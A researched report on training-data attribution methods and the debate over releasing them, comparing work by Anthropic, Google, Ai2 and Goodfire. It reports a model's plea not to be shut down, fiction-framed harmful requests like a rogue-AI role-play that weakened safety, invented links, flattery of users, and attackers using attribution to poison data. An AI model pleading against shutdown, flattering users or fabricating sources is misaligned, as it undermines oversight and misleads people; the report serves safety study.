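# Publishing tools that trace AI behaviour to training data: safety benefits, capability gains and release decisions

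## How training-data attribution works and why its release is disputed

Training-data attribution assigns each training example a number estimating how much it contributed to a model's behaviour. A large language model learns from billions of passages of text, and a person reading one of its answers cannot tell which passages shaped it. If a model gives dangerous advice, its developer can use attribution to look for the data behind the advice and remove it. Developers can also look for data that raises the model's test scores and add more of it. Because attribution serves both purposes, researchers disagree about which methods, code and results to publish.

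*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the influence function, the best-known tool for training-data attribution, to the robust statistics of the 1970s and credits Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang with bringing it to neural networks in 2017. By 2023, the AI company Anthropic had applied it to a language model with 52 billion parameters.

### The leave-one-out question

A document's leave-one-out effect is how much a model's behaviour would change if the model were trained on the same data without that document. Measuring this directly requires a new training run for every document, which is impractical for a large model, so most attribution methods estimate the effect from a model that has already been trained.

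A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z, and training lowers the average loss over all n examples. The gradient of the loss on an example lists how steeply that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the gradient determines the direction and size of the example's effect on them. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change. The query, f(θ), is a number that represents the behaviour under study, such as the log-probability of a particular answer.

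An influence function combines these into one product:

effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) × query gradient × inverse Hessian × training gradient

or, in symbols, f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient is z's pull on the parameters, which disappears when z is removed from the data. The inverse Hessian converts the lost pull into a shift in the parameters, which is large where the loss surface is flat and small where it is steep. The query gradient converts that shift into a change in behaviour. Many authors flip the sign so that a positive score marks an example that supports the behaviour. Under the convention in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, removing a positively scored example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

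A small example shows how accurate the approximation is. The data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ−z)² for each data point z. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. If the query is θ itself, the query gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient for the data point 10 is θ−z = 4−10 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 changes the mean by 1 × 1 × (−6) ÷ 4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is actually 2, a change of −2, so the formula underestimates the change by a quarter.

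The formula's estimate of −1.5 falls a quarter short because it uses the curvature of the full data set, a quarter of which came from the 10. Removing the 10 reduces the curvature, so the mean moves further than the formula predicts. Dividing −1.5 by three quarters corrects for this and gives exactly −2. Deng and colleagues describe this correction as a one-step Newton update, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data. In a data set of a million numbers, omitting the correction would cause an error of about one part in a million.

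The formula can also overshoot. If the query is the model's loss on a held-out number, 2, the current loss is ½(4−2)² = 2 and its gradient is 2, so the predicted effect of removing the 10 is 2 × 1 × (−6) ÷ 4 = −3. This would bring the loss to −1, but a squared loss cannot be negative, and the actual loss falls to 0. The error arises because the formula extends a straight line from the current model, while the true loss follows a curve.

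Neural networks pose a more serious problem, because the derivation assumes that one best setting of the parameters exists and that training reached it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that neither assumption holds. Many settings can fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse, and developers usually stop training before the loss settles. Earlier work by Bae and others had found that these two facts account for most of the error. It also found that the formula in practice approximates how the model would respond to extra weight on one example if a penalty kept its parameters and outputs close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. An influence score is evidence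 about models close to the trained one, and does not prove that a model trained without the example would lack the behaviour.

### Four families of method

The most direct approach is to train many models on different parts of the data and compare them. The simplest version removes one example at a time, but it fails on duplicates. If two identical documents carry a fact, deleting either one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. The Shapley value, borrowed from game theory, avoids this by averaging an example's contribution over every possible subset of the other examples. Calculating it exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs, which is 16 for the four numbers above and infeasible for any real data set. Datamodels, a related method that needs less computation, fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training data. Still, Cheng, Bae and colleagues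 (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, estimate that datamodels require training more than 100,000 networks. They rule out retraining for large language models and recommend it as the standard for checking other methods on small models.

Influence functions replace all that retraining with the formula, which requires inverting the Hessian. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, treats each layer separately and writes that layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones, one built from the signals entering the layer and one from the gradients at its output. It then corrects the size of the curvature along each direction. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues,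 2023) instead compresses every gradient by random projection until the matrix is small enough to invert directly. A developer can save the compressed gradients, one per training example, in a gradient store and search them again for each new query. Influence functions need only the finished model and its training data, with no record of the training run.

Unrolled differentiation does need that record. Training is a series of small steps, and leaving out an example changes the steps that used it. Each later step multiplies that change by (I − ηH), where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and the toy model's curvature of 1, the change shrinks by a tenth at each step, so an example seen early has less effect on the final model than one seen late. This approach doesn't assume that training had finished. MAGIC, one such method, computes an exact derivative through the whole run, but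 removing an example outright is a larger change than a derivative describes. SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each.

In 2024 Cheng and colleagues judged unrolling impractical for language models, but that judgement is now out of date. In *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library from the non-profit EleutherAI, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report running MAGIC on the fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model. Unrolling still requires checkpoints, the saved intermediate states of the model, which limits who can use it. Someone who downloads only a model's final weights can unroll their own fine-tuning but not the original training.

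The last family of methods compares internal representations. A network produces long lists of activations as it processes a text, and a training example scores highly if its activations resemble those of the query. This takes little compute because it needs no gradients, and it works well for finding examples of the same kind. It is only weakly connected to the leave-one-out question, because an example that closely resembles the query may also resemble thousands of others in the data, in which case removing it would make little difference. Park and colleagues tested similarity methods against retrained models and found that the methods could not make meaningful predictions, even where the retrieved examples looked convincing to people.

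### Text matches

Text-match tracing searches for passages of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. The leading example is OLMoTrace, from the research institute Ai2. Matches can be checked against the data, so they are good evidence of copying and memorisation. They are poor evidence of what caused the output, because a stock phrase may occur in ten thousand documents, none of which made any difference on its own.

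A training text can also influence an output that shares almost none of its words. When Grosse and colleagues studied a model's plea not to be shut down, the most influential passages for the 52-billion-parameter model were about survival and farewell, and shared little wording with the plea. That finding rests on influence estimates with the weaknesses described above, and on a search of only part of the training data. But Quirke and colleagues, citing several other studies, also say that usually neither wording nor meaning is enough to predict influence. The worry that attribution will strengthen models should apply less to text-match tools, because a list of verbatim matches does not rank data by its effect on training, but this is an inference that the sources do not discuss.

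### How researchers score the methods

To find out whether a method's scores are any good, researchers compare them with retraining on models small enough to retrain. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its output on the query.
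3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and recorded outputs, and average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means its predictions were no better than chance.

The toy data can show what scores well on the measure. Reversing the signs of the removal effects gives contributions of −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and +1.5 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. There are six ways to keep two of the four numbers.

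| Numbers kept | Sum of scores | Mean after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, 3 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3, 10 | 1.25 | 6.5 |

Both columns rise together, so the influence function has a perfect LDS of 1, even though it understates the effect of every removal by a quarter. The LDS measures only whether the predicted effects are in the right order, and ignores their size. This may be enough for a developer who wants to rank data, but it is not enough for one who needs to know how much of a dangerous ability will remain after a removal.

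The LDS also assumes that documents' contributions add up. For example, a model might learn a fact only if it is trained on one document from each of two pairs. Of the six possible two-document training sets, four would teach it the fact. But the four documents are interchangeable, so each gets the same score, every two-document set has the same total, and the LDS cannot reflect whether a method captures the pairing. In practice, this can leave a wide gap between the accuracy of a method's direct forecasts and its LDS. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), one predictor's direct forecasts had a correlation of 0.738 with the retraining results, but its LDS was 0.386.

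Chance in training lowers the score further. Two models trained on identical data differ because of their random starting points and the order of the examples, and even a perfect method cannot predict that noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured it in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. The noise had 3.43 times the variance of the signal for a small image classifier, and 0.39 times for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. By their formula, with the usual five repeats per subset, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 on the image task, compared with about 0.96 on the text task. Raw LDS scores from different experiments are therefore not comparable.

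The last limit is the amount of training needed to test a method's accuracy. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained 100 models on random halves of the data for its image-classification tests. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* also used 100 subsets and repeated each one as often as the budget allowed, because the scores of the leading methods rose with more repeats. Vary and colleagues devised corrections that reproduce the usual five-repeat score with two to five times fewer training runs. Nobody can train a frontier model even a few dozen times, so nearly all direct evidence about accuracy comes from small models or from fine-tuning. Random halves are also a gentle test, and a method that does well on them could do badly at predicting what happens when the most influential one per cent of the data is deleted.

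### One ranking, two uses

The influence formula is the same whether the behaviour being traced is harmful or useful. If f measures how readily a model gives instructions for making a weapon, a laboratory can make the model safer by ranking the training data by influence on f and deleting the top of the list. The same ranking can be used for data selection. If f measures the model's score on a programming benchmark, keeping the top of the list produces a stronger model. Both uses rely on the same training gradients, so a laboratory that has stored them for one purpose needs only a new query gradient for the other.

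Deng and colleagues describe how a developer can use attribution to select training data. The developer scores every example against an evaluation set, then keeps the examples above a threshold, keeps a fixed number from the top, or gives high scorers more weight. Most of the methods they list for language models aim to lower loss on a validation set. A few aim at safety, and these differ mainly in what the evaluation set contains. The survey also covers how an attacker could use attribution to remove the examples that keep a model well behaved, or to find benign ones that do damage. In 2024, He and colleagues showed that carefully chosen benign data could make a language model produce toxic output.

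Safety work may need more accurate attribution than model training does, though. Quirke and colleagues recommend the most exact and compute-intensive methods for filtering safety-relevant data such as biosecurity knowledge, where mistakes matter most. People who select data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, usually accept much rougher scores from small stand-in models or from scoring whole groups of documents at once. A rough ranking can raise the average quality of a data set while leaving plenty of hazardous text in it. Attribution methods that need little compute might therefore help model training before they help safety. This too is an inference from how people use the tools, and no study cited here has tested it.

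### The terms of the dispute

The case for caution draws on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He wanted to slow the technologies that create the gravest dangers and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He was concerned with the order in which technologies arrive. With molecular nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. This report uses "differential development" to mean the attempt to make protective technology advance faster than the technology that creates the risk.

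Attribution fits this scheme awkwardly because it can be both kinds of technology at once. Research done for safety can also increase what AI systems can do, an effect called capability spillover. Cheng and colleagues describe this problem without using the term. They expect attribution to help developers build smaller and more efficient models, which could speed up AI development and so raise large-scale risks in the short to medium term. They also expect it to help researchers understand how training data produces traits such as deceptiveness, and they believe this benefit will probably outweigh the harm in the long run. This is a judgement, and they do not quantify the benefit or the harm. They are also considering progress in attribution as a whole. Very little writing addresses the release of a particular attribution method, so most of the arguments come from debates about interpretability,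 the wider study of how models work inside.

Whether a release does harm depends on its counterfactual impact, meaning what it changes compared with what would have happened without it, so even a large spillover is not enough to establish harm. Leave-one-out attribution makes the same comparison for a training example. If three other groups would have published the same method within months, or if equivalent code is already public, publishing or withholding it makes little difference.

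The dispute over release therefore turns on four questions:

1. How much does attribution improve model training, compared with cheaper ways of choosing data?
2. How much does it improve safety, compared with ordinary filters and other tools for finding the causes of bad behaviour?
3. What would another release add to the libraries and papers that anyone can already download?
4. Who could use it, given that attribution needs access to the training data and, for large models, a great deal of computing power?

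The answers depend on one another. If a tool would greatly improve model training, that is a reason to withhold it only if its release would add something new and developers who lack it could use it. Large safety benefits are a reason to publish the tool only if people outside the laboratory that built it have models and data to use it on.

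## What Anthropic, Google, Ai2 and Goodfire released

Four organisations have published work that connects a language model's behaviour to its training data. Anthropic reported on its own models in August 2023. Google published TrackStar, a method that can search a whole pre-training corpus, in 2024. Ai2 opened OLMoTrace to the public in April 2025. In June 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described a way to predict, before training starts, what a model will learn from a data set. All four published a paper but made different choices about code, data, scores and access. Only Ai2 gave a reason for its choice when it announced the work.

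### Anthropic's influence functions, 2023

Anthropic wanted to know whether a model's answers come from memory or from something more sophisticated. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), its post accompanying the study, links that question to forecasting what AI systems will be able to do and to aligning them with human preferences. The training passages that most influenced an answer should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer if the model splices passages together, but may share little more than a theme with it if the model has learned broader concepts.

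Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to examine four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously examined this way was an image model with 300 million parameters. Even the largest of the four was far smaller than the leading models of 2023, and all four are now several generations old.

Two slow computations had limited influence functions to small models. One was the inverse Hessian. The usual procedure, LiSSA, approximates the answer iteratively, often over thousands of steps, and has to start again for each query. EK-FAC does the slow part once per model. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part with about three million numbers: two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices and a million corrections to the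 curvature. This approximation is easy to invert, and each new query then takes only a few matrix multiplications. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and took at most a tenth of the time.

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC's accuracy on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, comparing its estimates with the penalised form of retraining that influence functions approximate. EK-FAC evaluated the influence-function formula well, but the tests did not measure how well that formula predicts the result of a new training run.

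The other expense was computing the training gradients. Doing this for every passage in the pre-training data would cost as much as pre-training, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a simple search would repeat it for every query. Saving the gradients didn't help, because reading a full gradient from disk took longer than computing it again.

The team tried two ways to reduce this computation. The simpler was to shortlist the top 10,000 passages for each query with TF-IDF, a search-engine formula that favours documents sharing unusual words with the query. But this tends to leave out passages that influence a model without sharing the query's wording, which were among the most interesting to find. The second method, query batching, avoids this bias. The team compressed the query gradients enough to hold hundreds in memory, then computed each training gradient once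 and compared it with all of the stored query gradients.

Even with batching, they could search only part of the data. They estimated that, for most queries, five million unfiltered passages would contain as many highly influential ones as the shortlist did, and scanned at least ten million to be safe. Each passage had 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), so a scan covered at least five billion tokens.

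Larger models drew on passages with a more abstract connection to the query. For a word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends, the team picked out a legal document about the clips that secure a lift as an influence on the 810-million-parameter model. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem and the next worked out the average number of friends in a group of girls. Influence across languages also grew with model size. In the smallest model, English passages that strongly influenced an English query had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations.

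Apart from famous quotations, Grosse and colleagues could not identify a clear case in which the model had reproduced a whole sentence from its training data. Influence was concentrated, but not in just a handful of passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top one per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query. Removing a behaviour by deleting its sources may therefore mean deleting thousands of passages.

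More surprisingly, influence depended on word order. The team invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how strongly various training sentences would teach it. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply. Deleting the description then made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one passage had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the order reversed. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Grosse and colleagues caution that real training might transfer knowledge between word orders in ways the formula misses.

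A network processes text through a stack of layers, and EK-FAC can divide an influence score among them. On average the layers contributed about equally, but famous quotations and simple facts relied more on the upper layers, while arithmetic, programming and translation relied more on the middle ones. When the team counted only the middle layers, the most influential passages had the most abstract links to the query. Earlier researchers often examined only the final layer to save computing power, and these results suggest they missed much of what a language model learns.

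The study also looked at answers in which an early Anthropic assistant role-played a dangerous AI. For two of these answers, the most influential training passages for the largest model studied were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the assistant was imitating its training data rather than planning. They called the evidence weak, because a planning ability learned from very many examples might leave no single passage near the top of the ranking. The study also computed the influence scores on smaller models that had only been pre-trained, not on the larger, fine-tuned assistant that wrote the answers.

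Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. A more basic problem, they argued, is that a model's parameters can change without a matching change in its behaviour.

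Anthropic published the equations, the queries and many of the most influential passages. It did not offer the models, the training data or a full set of scores, and it announced no code in the post or the body of the paper. It gave no reason for these choices and did not mention its general review of publications. Grosse and colleagues list data poisoning and better model performance among the earlier uses of influence functions, but they do not discuss whether a method for larger models would help with either.

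Anyone can nevertheless download code for the method. *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* describes Kronfluence, a Python library that implements EK-FAC, and refers readers to the Anthropic paper for details. The library's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and change it. The code is in the GitHub account of Juhan Bae, one of the Anthropic paper's three lead authors, and the library's page does not mention Anthropic. Kronfluence therefore looks like an author's own implementation rather than the software that Anthropic ran on its 52-billion-parameter model.

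Anthropic's connection with attribution research continued after 2023 through Grosse, who gave Anthropic as one of his affiliations on *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*. In that paper, Bae, Lin and colleagues presented SOURCE, the method that divides a training run into segments. They designed it partly for models trained in several stages, which influence functions handle badly. In its 2023 post, Anthropic had named fine-tuning as the next step.

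### Google's TrackStar, 2024

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all of a model's pre-training data instead of a sample. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained models of up to eight billion parameters on C4, a public collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They hoped attribution would make models more transparent and improve training by helping developers curate data, including data for particular tasks.

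TrackStar reduces each passage to a short list of numbers:

1. Compute the passage's gradient, and divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. This stops a few large entries from drowning out the rest.
2. Compress the result by random projection to 65,536 numbers.
3. Correct for curvature, and turn down the directions that all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
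4. Scale the list to a length of one, so that a passage does not rank highly just because its gradient is large.

A query goes through the same steps, and its score with a passage is the dot product of their two lists. The gradient lists for C4 contain about 24 trillion numbers and fill 87 terabytes. Google needed to compute them only once, whereas Grosse and colleagues had to go through the training passages again for each new batch of queries.

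Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They measured how well it found passages that state each fact using the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a method 1 if the top passage states the fact, ½ if the second is the first to do so, and so on. They also tested whether the passages it retrieved would affect the model, by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measuring the change in the probability of the right answer. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts.

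| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Ordinary search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to state it. Many of these influential passages only hinted at the answer. For a question about a Dutch man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, and the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name. A few passages seemed irrelevant, including a podcast listing for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

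The one-step test measures the effect of showing a model a passage again at the end of training, not the effect of leaving that passage out of training altogether. It may also favour gradient-based methods, because a training step follows the gradient, although passages chosen by a plain comparison of gradients raised the probability by only 0.04 per cent.

The study also shows that good results on a small set of candidates are weak evidence about how a method will perform on a real training corpus. TRAK, the compressed-gradient method of Park and colleagues, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when tested with 300 wrong candidates per fact, but only 0.001 on the full set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the fall to TRAK's choice of output function and its failure to scale gradients to a common length.

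As a debugging exercise, the team looked at 1,592 questions on which the largest model's answers had been marked wrong. For 28.5 per cent of them, TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer. Often that answer was right. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key listed comedian. Most of the other passages matched the question only in part, which suggests that the model had been guessing.

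Google released the test questions, the model's outputs and a website for browsing influential passages. The website covers facts, common-sense reasoning, arithmetic and open-ended writing. In its slides on the work, Google DeepMind calls the accompanying GitHub repository a results viewer. The team did not announce a release of the TrackStar code, the eight-billion-parameter model or the 87-terabyte store, and gave no reason. Outsiders can therefore browse Google's results but cannot run new queries on its model. The equations and the training corpus are public, so anyone who could afford to train a model and compute the gradients could rebuild the method from the paper.

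### Ai2's OLMoTrace, 2025

With OLMoTrace, Ai2 let the public trace a model's new answers as it produced them. In the launch post of 9 April 2025, *Going beyond open data*, Liu (2025) presents the tool as part of Ai2's commitment to open models and open data, and justifies that commitment by its benefits to research and to public understanding of AI. Users of the Ai2 Playground, the institute's chat website, can click a button beneath an answer to highlight phrases that occur word for word in the training data and see the documents that contain them.

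In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) traced answers by matching text because they thought influence functions would require too much computation for trillions of tokens. They assumed that documents sharing an answer's wording were likely to have influenced it. The TrackStar results suggest that this is only partly true, since the passages found by keyword search had less than half the effect of those found by TrackStar.

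The speed comes from sorting the training data in advance. Suppose the data consist of one sentence, "the cat sat on the mat". The index lists every ending of that sentence in alphabetical order:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

The program finds the longest match for "the cat ran" by looking up where that phrase would go in the list, just before "the cat sat on the mat". The longest match must be at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries, so the program compares the phrase with both and finds "the cat". It searches from every token of the answer at once, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

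Each lookup halves the remaining list at every step, so about 40 steps are enough even for trillions of tokens. Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts, and each step takes two disk reads in each part, so each token of the answer needs 960 reads. At the disks' limit of 80,000 reads a second, an average answer of 458 tokens should take about 5.5 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations, the average was 4.46 seconds. The service runs on ordinary processors with 40 terabytes of disk. Google's gradient store uses more than twice that space for a corpus about 29 times smaller.

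OLMoTrace shows only the matches made of the rarest words, at most one for every 20 tokens in the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the results, and it rated the top document as relevant in 63.3 per cent of conversations.

At launch the tool covered three models. For the largest, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searched the data from every stage of training, which came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 released the core code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the training data were already public. Other developers can run the system on any model whose full training data they have.

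Ai2 staff used OLMoTrace to investigate why the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrongly gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, when its pre-training data stopped in December 2022. They found post-training examples containing the later date, and Ai2 then removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. The post-training examples are a convincing explanation because the date is so specific, but Liu does not report retraining the 13-billion-parameter model without them, or whether the larger model still gave that date.

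Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause or a citation. They acknowledge that the tool could make copyrighted text, personal information and toxic content in the training data easier to find, and they describe no filter to keep such material out of the results. Ai2 had already published the data, so the tool discloses nothing new, but it makes searching for a person's details much easier.

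Other researchers have since found uses for OLMoTrace and limits to it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to study how OLMo 2 32B makes moral judgements in different languages. Of the matching tokens, 86 per cent fell in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about one per cent in its final decisions. The matches showed where the model had reused wording, but very little about where its judgements came from. Small changes in wording can also stop the tool from finding a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether it could find the original source of computer code after the variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by roughly 30 to 45 points in mean reciprocal rank, because each new name broke up a match.

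Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a newer family of models on 20 November 2025. Ai2 connected them to OLMoTrace in the Playground, according to the text of the announcement on Hacker News. The tool still worked by showing documents that contain matching text, as Ai2 (2025) described in its December newsletter. Text matches alone cannot establish Ai2's stronger claim, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, that users can trace the model's behaviour to the data and training decisions that produced it.

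As Willison notes, Ai2 also publishes Olmo's full training data, training process and checkpoints along with the weights, so outsiders can run other attribution methods on the same models. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions to look for the kinds of data behind a model's social reasoning.

### Goodfire's predictive data debugging, 2026

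Goodfire also used Ai2's public Olmo training pipeline to develop predictive data debugging, according to Ai2, and announced the method on 11 June 2026. The method applies to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Developers want the model to learn what makes the better answers good, but it may also learn other traits those answers share, such as length or flattery.

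Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* explains how to look for such lessons before training. Researchers run the preference data through a model whose internal concepts they have already identified, and find the concepts that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Training should strengthen the concepts more common in the preferred answers and weaken those more common in the rejected ones. Goodfire reports that its predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in what models went on to learn (an R² of 0.9). Developers can then trace a predicted change to groups of examples and alter the data or the training. The approach is closer to comparing internal representations than to influence functions.

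Goodfire tested models from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of the tests used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for Olmo, but for the largest model Goodfire used a similar data set, Tulu 3. Training on either set improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced the problem partly to pairs in which a fictional setting was the excuse for a harmful request. In one, the model is asked to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer, and it plays along in the preferred answer. After Goodfire corrected for such examples, training improved performance by a similar amount without the loss of safety.

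Goodfire's corrections worked less well on other problems. Preference training led models to give more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented. The corrections only partly reduced the number of these links. They also did not remove the models' tendency to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, a problem that broad tests of flattery had missed.

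Goodfire tested the method against a known cause by adding mentions of goblins to some of the answers in the training data. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its responses, including those on unrelated subjects. The method identified the tainted data, and the corrections removed the effect. This is better evidence of cause than a text match, because Goodfire changed the training and observed the result. However, it applies to groups of examples, not to the contribution of any single one. All these results come from Goodfire, which sells the tool.

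Goodfire published its findings in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) and put a browser for the Dolci results online, but it did not announce a release of the code. Developers who want to examine their own data must apply to use Silico, Goodfire's commercial platform (Goodfire, *Build AI models the way you write software*). The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast episode with Goodfire's chief technology officer, puts the price for businesses at $1,000 per user per month and says discounts and grants for safety researchers will follow. Goodfire gave no reason for limiting access when it announced the method.

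Goodfire eventually wants developers to be able to describe the model they want in plain language and learn which data would produce it. This would help improve both safety and capabilities.

### The four decisions compared

When announcing their work, none of the four organisations discussed whether the release might speed up the development of stronger models, though they may have considered this privately. In the table, "not offered" means the organisation did not announce a public release of the item with the work.

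| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google, 2024 | Ai2, 2025 | Goodfire, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Understand how models generalise, for forecasting and alignment | Transparency and data curation | Let anyone see where a model may have learned its wording | Predict and prevent unwanted effects of preference training |
| Method | Influence functions with EK-FAC | Compressed gradients in a searchable store | Exact text matching | Concepts inside an interpreted model |
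| Largest model | 52 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
| Data examined | At least 10 million passages, part of the corpus | 160 billion tokens, the whole corpus | 4.6 trillion tokens from all training stages | About 260,000 preference pairs in the main data set |
| Made public | Paper, queries, many top passages | Paper, test questions, outputs, results viewer | Paper, core code, training data, live tool | Paper, browser for one data set |
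| Not offered | Code, models, training data, full scores | Method code, model, gradient store | No major part held back | Code; tools available only on request |
| Reason given | None | None | Openness helps research and public understanding | None for limiting access |

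## The case for publishing openly

Most arguments for openness come from a 2023 debate about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network step by step. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and LawrenceC set out the basic case for publishing and collected opinions from other researchers, including Nate Soares, who would have preferred to share such work only within a closed community. When attribution researchers released OLMoTrace in 2025 and Bergson in 2026, they explained what open tools are good for but did not weigh those benefits against faster progress in AI capabilities.

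### Relative numbers

Far more people work on making models stronger than on understanding them. One commenter on the 2023 post thought this imbalance was almost enough reason to publish, because publishing should help interpretability progress relative to capabilities much more than secrecy would.

Suppose 100 people study how models work, 10,000 people try to improve them, and a newly published method saves each group ten person-years of work. The smaller group gains a tenth of its annual output and the larger group a thousandth. But this assumes both groups save the same total work. If the method instead makes everyone 5 per cent more productive, both groups speed up by 5 per cent, regardless of size. If it makes the larger group 10 per cent more productive and the smaller group 5 per cent, capabilities research moves further ahead. The sizes of the groups are therefore not enough to show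 which benefits more without an estimate of how much each person gains.

People disagreed about that estimate. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn argued, by analogy with research on biological risks, that an advance in interpretability lets people align a model with fewer resources than they would need to push capabilities beyond the state of the art. A commenter objected that having many poor or publicly posted tools could lower humanity's chances of survival.

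Others used the same head count to argue against publishing. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about a language-model design inspired by interpretability research, reasoned that any advance can serve either alignment or capabilities. Because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it, the commenter argued, most of the use will go to capabilities. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, likewise pointed to the greater numbers and resources on the capabilities side.

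Another participant in the case-study discussion saw a gap in this reasoning. If capabilities research is easier because there are many ways to make progress, one more way adds little. But a group with no workable approach could gain a great deal from its first. How much attribution would help developers depends on how well they can already choose data without it.

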